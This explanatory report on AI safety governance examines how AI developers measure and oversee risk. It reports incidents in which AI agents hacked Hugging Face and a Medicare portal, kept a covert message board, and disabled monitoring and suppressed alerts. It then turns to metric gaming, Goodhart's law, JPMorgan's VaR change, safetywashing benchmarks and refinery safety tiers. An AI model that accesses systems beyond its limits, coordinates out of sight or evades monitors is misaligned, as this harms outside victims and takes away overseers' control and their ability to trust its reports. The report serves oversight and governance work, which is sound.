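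| When OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| How the public learned of OpenAI's role | From OpenAI, on 21 July | From the Australian prime minister, in late September |

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked it "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible after a 19 July alert about its own network, which the agents were also attacking. Responders saw no connection with Hugging Face at first, but the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

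OpenAI was therefore somewhat lucky to find out when it did. The activity that set off the alert had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might not have found out until Hugging Face identified it as the source. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the FBI knew about the hacking before OpenAI noticed it.

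The Medicare case is more worrying for deciding where to put monitors, because it happened during ordinary research, and a company that monitored only its hacking tests would have missed it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Monitoring only hacking tests would also have missed the earliest trouble with the package server, which began on 8 May when an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open the files it needed.

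The agent's access went unnoticed for about 55 days, and OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. Better monitoring coverage could have shortened the first period but not the second, because OpenAI already knew about the access by then.

Anthropic's incidents arose from a simpler failure, which was that its tests had internet access they weren't supposed to have. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July. They had occurred in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and a harmful software package that one model published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. Planting a harmless attempt to contact an outside server before each run would probably have exposed the error.

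The first disclosure by another company came nine days after OpenAI's. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, notes that Meta also reported a similar breach in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing is consistent with OpenAI's announcement having prompted the other companies to check their records, though it doesn't prove this. If so, their earlier incident counts were low partly because nobody had checked those records for breaches.

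Agents can also create gaps in monitoring coverage. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A board that receives a coverage figure should therefore ask whether the agents could have changed it.

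### Bad news that stops on its way up

OpenAI's staff came across the agents' message board at least twice before July. An internal team noticed it in late May. The responders to the 27 June alert, who let the evaluation continue, also noticed it. When the server failed a week later, the response leaders didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They blocked the routes that the agents had used, and rebuilding the server happened to erase the notes. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

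The leaders of one response did not know about the message board, although another group of responders at the same company had known about it eight days earlier. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid the earlier finding. A shared record of unusual behaviour that every new response team had to check would have been an easy safeguard.

Wording can also obscure a risk. OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter blog post it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission of failure. Directors who read only summaries depend on such choices at every level of reporting.

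The Australian government was also slow, though it had no reason to protect OpenAI. OpenAI had sent its warning to a public inbox for security tips, and staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. They spent the next working days checking that the flaw was real, rated the incident low-impact, and told senior colleagues in stages. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. An official later said the agency had focused first on verifying and fixing the problem.

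OpenAI had similarly chosen to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that summarises the company's explanation. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Australia's prime minister said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

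The people responsible should hear about a finding while staff are still checking it. A company can require a short notice within a day, stating how uncertain the finding is, and a verified account later. Some notices will be false alarms, but these do little harm if executives don't punish the people who send them.

Fear can keep bad news from reaching senior managers at all. The CSB found that staff at Texas City were not encouraged to report safety problems and that some feared retaliation. At OpenAI, dismissals linked to contact with outside evaluators may have made other employees more cautious, whatever the company's reasons for the dismissals.

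However, senior managers sometimes receive bad news and do too little about it. After three deaths at BP's Texas City refinery in 2004, a safety plan for 2005 warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. The CSB found that surveys and audits had identified serious problems and that managers at all levels had responded too little and too late. The Baker Panel concluded that BP's executives either hadn't received refinery-level information about the deficiencies or hadn't responded to it effectively. A company should record who received a warning and what they decided, so that people can tell these two failures apart afterwards.

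### What California alleges

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations that no court has tested.

The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, although it left out or removed safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its protections were inadequate. The state argues that this made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

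The state claims that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says that its own alert of 19 July started the investigation that led it to contact Hugging Face. In either account, Hugging Face may have noticed the attack first.

The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the Attorney General's office has called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The two descriptions aren't equivalent, because a developer can lose control of an agent without the agent doing harm.

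The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control, how many runs OpenAI examined and over what period. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. A director should want to know whether the board's safety committee saw the full list before the Attorney General's office heard the number.

OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out for a problem common to all the major labs. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He cited its published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

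The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the claim that other companies have the same problem, but they don't show whether OpenAI responded properly to its own warnings. The state's phrase "ignored or missed" combines two failures. A company misses a warning when nobody is looking or nobody understands what they see, and ignores one when someone who understands the danger lets the activity continue. OpenAI's account clearly includes missed warnings. It isn't clear whether anyone ignored one, because OpenAI hasn't explained in any detail why staff let the June evaluation continue or what they understood at the time.

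The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, KPBS reports. If the case reaches trial, internal messages may show at what level of the company the warnings stopped.

### A register of unmeasured risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a partial remedy in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Under the heading "Measure", NIST asks them to choose metrics for the most significant risks first, and to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. It also asks them to consider how to track risks that have no metric yet. NIST warns that failing to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is high or low.

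A developer may decide not to monitor certain work because monitoring costs too much, and a larger budget could change that. Other gaps in measurement require research. For example, nobody has a reliable way to tell how often a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The board should see the two kinds of gap listed separately, because otherwise a list of things the company cannot measure could include things it hasn't paid to measure.

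NIST doesn't prescribe a format. An invented register might look like this:

| Risk | Why there is no figure | What the company does meanwhile | If nothing has changed by the review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate runs share information | Staff haven't agreed on what counts | Read a random sample of files on shared servers | Give each run its own server |
| Agents on ordinary research tasks enter outside systems | Full monitoring would cost too much | Monitor a random 5% of runs | Cut off internet access for unmonitored runs |
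| Agents disable their monitors | A disabled monitor records nothing | Compare its logs with separate server logs | Keep stronger models out of that environment |
| Models behave well only in tests | No reliable method exists | Audit real work after each release | Restrict the next release to a small group |

The last column is the most important because a stated consequence gives managers a reason to find a measure or accept a restriction. Without it, they can record a risk, feel that they have dealt with it and carry the same entry forward for years. For gaps in monitoring, the company could also assume an unfavourable ratio in the coverage formula until it has evidence for a better one.

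A register could have helped OpenAI in June 2026. KPBS reports that the company later admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. So some people knew about at least part of the gap, and any of them could have entered evaluations without monitors in the register. The agents' message board was harder to foresee, but the team that saw it in late May could have added it then.

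In a lawsuit like California's, a dated register of known and unmeasured risks could be evidence that the company understood the danger and went ahead anyway. Lawyers may therefore want vague entries or no register at all. Regulators could weaken this incentive by giving credit for candid entries that led to action, although they can't promise that private plaintiffs will do the same. A company that keeps no register may also struggle to show that it took the risks seriously.

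The risk register can contain only risks that somebody has thought of. To find others, a company has to learn from odd events and search for failures it didn't expect.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide information before a disaster happens. On 8 May, the agent with the spreadsheet tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. On 26 May, other agents succeeded in a similar way. If a report of that success had reached someone with the authority to stop the runs, OpenAI would have had about 46 days' warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

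A developer with millions of agent runs can't investigate every blocked request, but it could sort them by what prevented the harm. If the firewall blocked the request and the alarm sounded, the controls worked and counting it may be enough. If the agent failed only because it ran out of time, the company was lucky and should investigate as though the attempt had succeeded. Every report should therefore state what prevented the harm and which safeguards were still in place.

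Collecting reports doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes the cause. The CSB identified at least eight serious incidents involving the same vent system at Texas City between 1994 and 2004. Some released clouds of flammable vapour that could have exploded if ignited, but BP kept the vent stack in service.

OpenAI's public reporting framework has a different weakness. It delays reports on some of the most serious cases, so readers of the public list get too favourable an impression. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. When the company launched the framework on 16 September with six reports, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least five weeks, but Tom's Hardware notes that the announcement didn't appear to mention it. It is reasonable not to publicise a flaw in a government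 website before the owner can fix it, but none of the reasons for the Slow Track justifies delay in telling the victim or the company's own directors.

Near-miss reports also depend on somebody noticing. No employee could have reported the Medicare breach in June, because nobody at OpenAI had seen it.

### Searching without a list

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through the records of what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Such a search can find events that alerts, indicators and employees all missed at the time. OpenAI also plans regular audits for new kinds of misalignment and wants its own models to attack its research systems continuously.

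Such searches tend to look for problems like those in the last disaster. OpenAI, for example, tuned the monitors for its retrospective review to the kinds of behaviour seen in July. The results are also hard to interpret, because a team that has found 20 problems doesn't know whether there were 21 or 200.

A company can get a rough idea by having two teams search the same records independently. Ecologists use this approach to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, so it seems to catch about two-thirds of incidents, and its own 20 imply a total of about 30. In general,

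estimated total = first team's finds × second team's finds ÷ finds in common.

The teams have found 25 different incidents, so about five probably remain undiscovered. If only three incidents had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, and the teams would have found 32 of them. So a small overlap is a reason to keep looking, even when both lists are long.

The estimate is too low if the teams have the same blind spots, because they will find the same incidents and miss the same ones. This is a serious problem for AI developers, because two teams that use the same model to read the records are hardly independent. METR, an evaluation group, testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

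One team should use a different model, or have people read samples by hand, and its instructions should let it report anything strange, even if no rule forbids it. Under such instructions, the team could have reported an agent's note on a package server asking for a missing file.

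## What happens when people are rewarded for an indicator?

A team with permission to report anything strange may still do little searching if its managers judge it on how many planned tests it finishes. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a pattern in the data usually breaks down when somebody starts to use it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The law is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

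Some measures remain useful when they become targets, so Goodhart's law isn't a law in the strict sense. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the true goal, particularly on how often that gap is very large. In the weak form of the law, increasing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, while in the strong form it does harm.

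### Honest drift, selective reporting and gaming

An indicator can become misleading even if everyone is honest. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a monitor, tests each on 50 planted violations and keeps the one with the best score. If every version really catches 80% of violations, the best score will typically be about 90% by luck. The team reports 90% in good faith, but the monitor does worse in use. Testing the chosen version again on new cases would correct the figure.

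Choosing the luckiest score is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, one of four mechanisms that *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the extremal kind, the link between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values. For example, a monitor whose score on planted cases rises from 60% to 90% has probably become better at its job, but one that engineers have tuned until it scores 100% may recognise only those cases. In the causal kind, raising the measure doesn't affect the goal, much as cutting minor injuries at Texas City did nothing to prevent an explosion. In the adversarial kind, somebody games the measure on purpose.

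Selective reporting falls between honest drift and gaming, because each published figure can be true. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs, and a team tests it in batches of 100 runs. One batch has about a 13% chance of showing no violations. If the team runs five batches and reports only the best one, the chance of reporting no violations rises to about 51%. To prevent this, the team can commit in advance to the number of runs and report all of them.

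Deliberate gaming means raising the number while knowing that this does nothing for the goal. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. An engineer could do the same by telling the monitoring team in advance which violations she will plant. Holmstrom and Milgrom were most interested, though, in the teacher who doesn't cheat but spends less time on whatever the test leaves out.

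### A worker with two tasks

Critics of bonuses based on test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills in the exams. Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model in which this happens. In its simplest form, a worker divides her effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The personal cost of the work depends only on her total effort, and her pay depends only on the measured task:

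pay = fixed wage + bonus rate × measured effort.

They also assume that workers are willing to do some work without a bonus, and that the employer gets nothing of value if workers ignore the unmeasured task.

Suppose a tester at an AI developer has to run planned evaluations and look for unknown failures. The company can count the evaluations but can't observe how hard she searches. She is happy to work 40 hours a week. The fatigue and lost leisure from working *h* hours a week are as bad for her as losing (*h* − 40)² dollars. The value of her work to the company is the hours she spends on evaluations multiplied by the hours she spends searching.

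With fixed pay, she works 40 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she follows her manager's instructions. If she spends 20 hours on each task, the value is 20 × 20 = 400.

Now the company adds a bonus of $20 for each hour's worth of completed evaluations. Moving an hour from searching to evaluations earns her $20 without adding to her total hours, so she moves all of them. She also works longer, stopping at 50 hours, when $20 no longer makes up for the effort of another hour. The company gets 50 hours of evaluations and no searching, so the value is 50 × 0 = 0.

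A smaller bonus doesn't help. At $1 an hour she works only half an hour longer than before, but still gains by moving every hour to evaluations. Fixed pay is better for the company even though the evaluations are easy to count and she responds strongly to money.

Real testers wouldn't stop searching entirely for a dollar. Many of them took the job because they worry about failures nobody has thought of, and some would search in their own time. The result also depends on the tasks competing with each other. If running evaluations makes searching easier, for instance because the tester notices odd entries in the logs, a bonus for evaluations can encourage both. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when the tasks complement each other like this. If searching were useful but not essential, the company might accept less of it in return for more evaluations.

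Still, the general conclusion seems sound for safety teams. The harder one duty is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be for any duty that competes with it for time. A company that pays its testers per completed evaluation should expect them to complete many evaluations but find few surprises, and it may take the lack of surprises as good news.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A developer could judge one team on completed evaluations and pay a separate team a fixed salary to look for unknown failures. The first team could then have a strong incentive without drawing effort away from the search. But that team, which sees the most logs, would have little reason to follow up anything odd. The developer could reduce this problem by moving staff between the teams every few months.

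### JPMorgan changes its ruler

A limit can create an incentive even if nobody's bonus depends on it directly, because staying under the limit lets people carry on with their work. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how this happened at the bank in 2012.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank measured the risk using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. In January 2012, the office's trades pushed the whole bank above its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Executives temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the office waited for approval of a new VaR model it had developed itself.

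The bank adopted the model at the end of the month, and the office's reported VaR fell at once from $132 million to $66 million, although the portfolio was no safer than before. The traders then roughly tripled the portfolio's size during the first quarter, and it lost at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. JPMorgan withdrew the new model in May after finding errors in how it worked.

It is hard to say how much of this was gaming. The office argued that the old model overstated the risk, and some staff probably believed it. A bank should also be able to replace a bad model. But the people who wanted more room under the limit designed the new model, and executives knew beforehand that it would lower the figure. Whatever the motive, a director comparing January's VaR with February's would have seen what looked like a large fall in risk, when no such fall had happened.

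An AI developer has even more freedom to change its measures, because most of them have no settled method. Anthropic, for example, has changed its definition of automated research twice since February 2026. The changes may well have been improvements, but they make it harder to compare models released before and after them.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Sometimes a safety score improves without anyone working on safety or changing how the score is defined. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far common safety benchmarks merely track a model's general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

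They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated and −100% means one reverses the other.

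| Benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
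| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The first four safety benchmarks in the table therefore tracked general ability at least as closely as the capability tests did. Scores on many safety benchmarks also rose with the computing power used to train the model. A manager with a bonus for raising TruthfulQA scores could probably have earned it by waiting for the next, larger model.

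The figures in the last two rows, by contrast, are negative. Higher scores mean safer behaviour throughout the table, so more capable models did worse on these measures. A team that kept sycophancy constant from one model to the next may have done valuable work, but it would have earned no bonus for improvement. Companies could address both problems by comparing each score with what they would expect from a model of that capability.

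Ren and colleagues also found that small changes in an indicator's definition matter. One example is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score works well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but across models it mostly reflects which model is more accurate.

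The highly correlated benchmarks in the study can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the cause. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, because a test that gave random scores would also have a low correlation. The study used models that are now old, including Llama-3 and Mixtral, and later work has had more mixed results.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for agents and found that models with similar capability scores could differ in safety, depending on which organisation made them. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for misaligned behaviour and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It reports that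 safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general gains in ability would have predicted. So a developer's own safety work seems to make a difference that can be measured.

Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design weapons, which GPT-2 couldn't do no matter how badly it behaved. A score for refusing harmful requests doesn't measure how much harm follows when the model fails to refuse.

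*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label ranked models consistently, while those with the same safety label did not. The study doesn't take this as evidence that the tests are badly made, since a concept such as safety may have many dimensions. But a company can get different results depending on which respectable safety test it uses. If it chooses the test after seeing the results, it can publish a favourable one without falsifying anything. The temptation to do this will grow if public rankings of companies become targets too.

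### Pay and release dates

It isn't clear whether any frontier developer ties pay to a safety measure. In late 2025, OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness, who would work on reducing harms from its models (Fortune, 2025). Equity ties part of that person's pay to the value of the company's shares rather than to a safety measure. If delaying a release lowers that value, whoever recommended the delay loses money. A disaster would lower it too, but a disaster is uncertain and may come after they have sold their shares. A developer could avoid this conflict by paying only cash to the people who judge its models, although a young company may not have enough.

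Pay linked to AI is still rare among listed companies and mostly has nothing to do with safety. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI in Incentive Plans* reports a review of about 2,500 US proxy statements filed in 2026 (the documents companies send shareholders before a vote). Only 58 companies, or 2%, included AI in executives' incentives, and about seven of those used an explicit AI metric. AI goals can also displace other goals. The Forum's *AI as a Performance Metric* gives the example of the clothing company Ralph Lauren, which planned to replace citizenship and sustainability measures in its bonus formula with AI ones.

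Release dates depend on indicators more often than pay seems to. METR notes that most developers' safety policies use test results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. xAI's short-lived limits on two test scores tied release to a safety measure even more directly. Such rules are sensible, but they reward passing the way a large bonus would. If a launch is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, everyone whose budget or equity depends on it has a reason to prefer tests that the model passes.

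A company can follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to use fixed pay by giving a tester the same salary whatever she finds. It can't simply apply that advice to releases, because it has to treat a dangerous model differently from a safe one. It therefore has to keep the threshold and make the measure harder to game.

### What the defences can do

The most familiar defence is to pair indicators that are hard to cheat on at the same time. A monitor that flags every run has a perfect detection rate, but a company that also tracks false alarms would notice the problem. For the testing team, the company could count new kinds of failure as well as completed evaluations. That would give the team credit for searching for failures, although it could then inflate the count by reporting one fault as five.

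Paired indicators also don't help if managers explain away the one that looks bad. JPMorgan tracked several measures of risk, and Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of its Chief Investment Office's limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. An AI developer should decide in advance who investigates when two indicators disagree, and should not let the owner of the better-looking one settle the disagreement.

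Having another team run the measurement deals more directly with JPMorgan's problem. The team whose work is under test shouldn't choose the planted cases, exclude awkward results or rewrite the formula. However, outsiders may misunderstand the system and write unrealistic tests, and they aren't independent if their bonuses depend on the same launch. JPMorgan had a separate group that reviewed models, and it still approved the new one, so the second team needs the time and authority to refuse.

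Unannounced tests make it harder to prepare for the measurement instead of the job. Planted cases sent to the person on duty overnight, for example, should come without warning. One such drill a month is weak statistical evidence, since even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a failure rate of about 22%. But frequent drills can lead staff to assume that every alarm is a drill, so the rule should be to stop the run first and ask afterwards. Unannounced tests work better on people than on models, because a model may recognise an artificial situation even without being warned.

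Versioned definitions take little effort and would have helped at JPMorgan. Each indicator's definition gets a version number, and whoever changes the definition must record the reason and report both the old and new figures for a while. Suppose a monitor catches 160 of 200 planted violations, or 80%. Its team then decides that 20 of the 40 missed cases were unrealistic and drops them. The detection rate rises to 160 out of 180, or 89%, although the monitor hasn't changed. The team may be right about the 20 cases, but a director who sees both figures can ask to see the dropped cases. If the company derived its threshold under the old definition, it also has to derive a new one.

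The last defence is to use indicators to prompt questions, not to set pay. This follows most closely from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and for testers it is probably right. A fall in completed evaluations might mean that the team is slacking or that it has found a problem that takes a month to investigate, and a manager can find out by asking. But even without a bonus, people have an incentive to improve the numbers, because they want promotions, larger budgets and fewer uncomfortable meetings, and they will learn which numbers prompt their manager's questions. An indicator that only prompts questions can also be ignored, so it can't replace a threshold that stops a release.

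### If nobody counts safety

If a company took JPMorgan's experience as a reason to replace its safety indicators with judgement, its other indicators would remain. Executives would still have a precise launch date, user count and revenue forecast. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, launching the product would be the measured task and safety the unmeasured one, so effort would move towards the launch. A safety team that could offer only a general sense of unease would often lose an argument with a team that could say how much money each week of delay costs.

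This is a good reason to keep some imperfect indicators, but not all of them. The $66 million that JPMorgan reported was worse than no figure, because it let the traders carry on as if the risk had fallen. A safety score that rises whenever the company trains a larger model could do the same. An indicator should at least get worse when a safeguard gets worse. The company can test this by weakening the safeguard in a closed environment and checking that the indicator worsens.

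Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also offers a remedy that doesn't require measuring safety. An employer that can't reward a task can instead reduce the rewards for tasks that compete with it. Before a developer ties anyone's bonus to a safety score, it should therefore stop tying bonuses to launch dates for everyone who runs or judges safety tests.

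## Have safety indicators worked in other hazardous industries?

Like AI developers, refineries and nuclear plants are under pressure to keep producing, and both industries have used safety indicators long enough to have a track record. American refineries have reported counts of serious releases since 2011, and the US nuclear regulator began giving reactors colour-coded ratings in 2000.

### Two indicators for each barrier

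Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), worked with the chemical industry's trade association to write *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical companies usually called HSG254. The guide came out a year after the Texas City explosion, but according to its foreword, the work stemmed from an investigation of earlier incidents at BP's Grangemouth site in Scotland.

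A company using the guide lists what could go wrong, the controls that should prevent it, and what each control should achieve. For each control, it then sets a lagging indicator that shows whether the control achieved that result, and one or two leading indicators that show whether people are doing the work needed to keep it effective. HSE calls this "dual assurance".

HSE's worked example is a site where 160 storage tanks receive chemicals from ships. Instruments and alarms should warn staff before a tank overflows. The lagging indicator is the number of critical instruments and alarms that fail to operate as designed. An alarm that fails a routine test counts, even if nothing has spilled. The leading indicators are the shares of tests and repairs that staff complete on schedule.

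Comparing the leading and lagging indicators can reveal problems that either would miss alone. If staff do all the tests and repairs on time but alarms keep failing, the maintenance programme probably isn't working. If the tests are late but no alarm fails, HSE suspects that the leading indicator is too far removed from what keeps the alarms working. But the late tests may simply not have caused a failure yet. A site that averages one failure every two years has about a 61% chance of a year without one.

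HSE also wants each leading indicator to have a tolerance, the point at which senior managers are told about a problem. The management team sets the tolerance, rather than the person responsible for the work, so that a head of maintenance, for example, can't decide how late maintenance may be.

### Four tiers

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that BP had collected some information that could have served as process safety indicators but hadn't used it systematically. In 2007, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a national standard for such indicators. API published the first edition of the standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, in 2010. It sorts indicators into four tiers, from serious releases at the top to routine safety work at the bottom.

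The table uses one barrier, the alarm and automatic shut-off on an outdoor tank, to illustrate the tiers. The tank holds a highly flammable liquid that boils below 35 °C. The events are invented, but the limits come from API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022).

| Tier | What it covers | The tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | The shut-off fails and at least 500 kg escapes within an hour, or a fire causes at least $100,000 in direct damage |
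| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Between 50 and 500 kg escapes within an hour, or a fire causes at least $2,500 in damage |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | The liquid rises too high and the shut-off stops the pump, or the alarm fails a test |
| 4 | Safety work and management systems | Staff complete 92% of alarm tests on schedule |

A release can reach Tier 1 for other reasons, such as an injury that keeps a worker off the job or an official order for neighbours to stay indoors. API counts contractors, like those who died at Texas City, as well as employees.

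Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly and use Tiers 3 and 4 internally. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from an engineering body with more than 200 corporate members, considers Tiers 3 and 4 too specific to each site to compare companies. It also warns that near-miss reports often rise when a company starts to collect them, and that this rise can be a good sign.

An event's tier can depend on luck. If the shut-off fails and an operator happens to walk past after a minute, 40 kg may escape and the event stays in Tier 3, but if she walks past after 15 minutes, the same failure may be in Tier 1. CCPS therefore wants companies to decide how thoroughly to investigate a near miss partly by what it could have caused.

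In 2022, the CSB judged API's standard an "acceptable alternative" to what it had asked for. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the drafting committee included no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders, although API had invited a wide range of people to take part.

### Did serious releases become rarer?

API publishes yearly event rates for American refineries, measured per 200,000 hours worked, the same basis as the injury rate. In 2025, refineries reported 77 Tier 1 events, a rate of 0.0574. API prefers a five-year average because single years fluctuate. By that measure, the Tier 1 rate has fallen 33% since 2012 and the Tier 2 rate has fallen 34%.

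Those declines depend heavily on the starting point. The "five-year" average for 2012 covers only 2011 and 2012 because no earlier data existed. The Tier 1 rate in 2011 was by far the highest in the series. The declines are 26% and 28% when measured from 2015, the first year with a full five-year average.

The definitions changed too. CCPS notes that the second edition of the standard, in April 2016, revised the thresholds for both tiers. Tier 1 events fell from 147 in 2015 to 84 in 2016. That is too large a drop to put down to chance, but some of it may have come from the new thresholds rather than from safer refineries. A comparison that starts after the change is less flattering:

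| Period | Average Tier 1 rate | Average Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 0.0882 | 0.2215 |
| 2016–2020 | 0.0606 | 0.1624 |
| 2021–2025 | 0.0655 | 0.1605 |

Almost all the improvement came between the first two periods, and API acknowledges that the averages have since plateaued. Some of the early improvement was probably real, because the Tier 2 rate fell by 16% between 2012 and 2015, before the thresholds changed. But the number of reporting refineries rose from 78 to 95 over the same years, and the added refineries may have had better records.

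The denominator can also be misleading. Between 2019 and 2021, Tier 1 events fell from 102 to 96, but the rate rose by 27% because hours worked fell by about a quarter. API chose hours because companies already record them and they are somewhat related to harm, but a refinery full of flammable liquid doesn't become much less dangerous when fewer people work there.

Trade bodies report larger successes. *Health & Safety*, from AFPM, an association of refiners and petrochemical companies, claims that Tier 1 rates have halved over a decade. Its figures cover petrochemical plants as well as refineries, so they don't necessarily contradict API's. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that its members have had 24% fewer Tier 1 events since 2017, and that 88% of such events scored between 0 and 3 on a severity scale that runs to 135. Even in Tier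 1, then, most events are fairly small, and the count gives each the same weight as an explosion like the one at Texas City.

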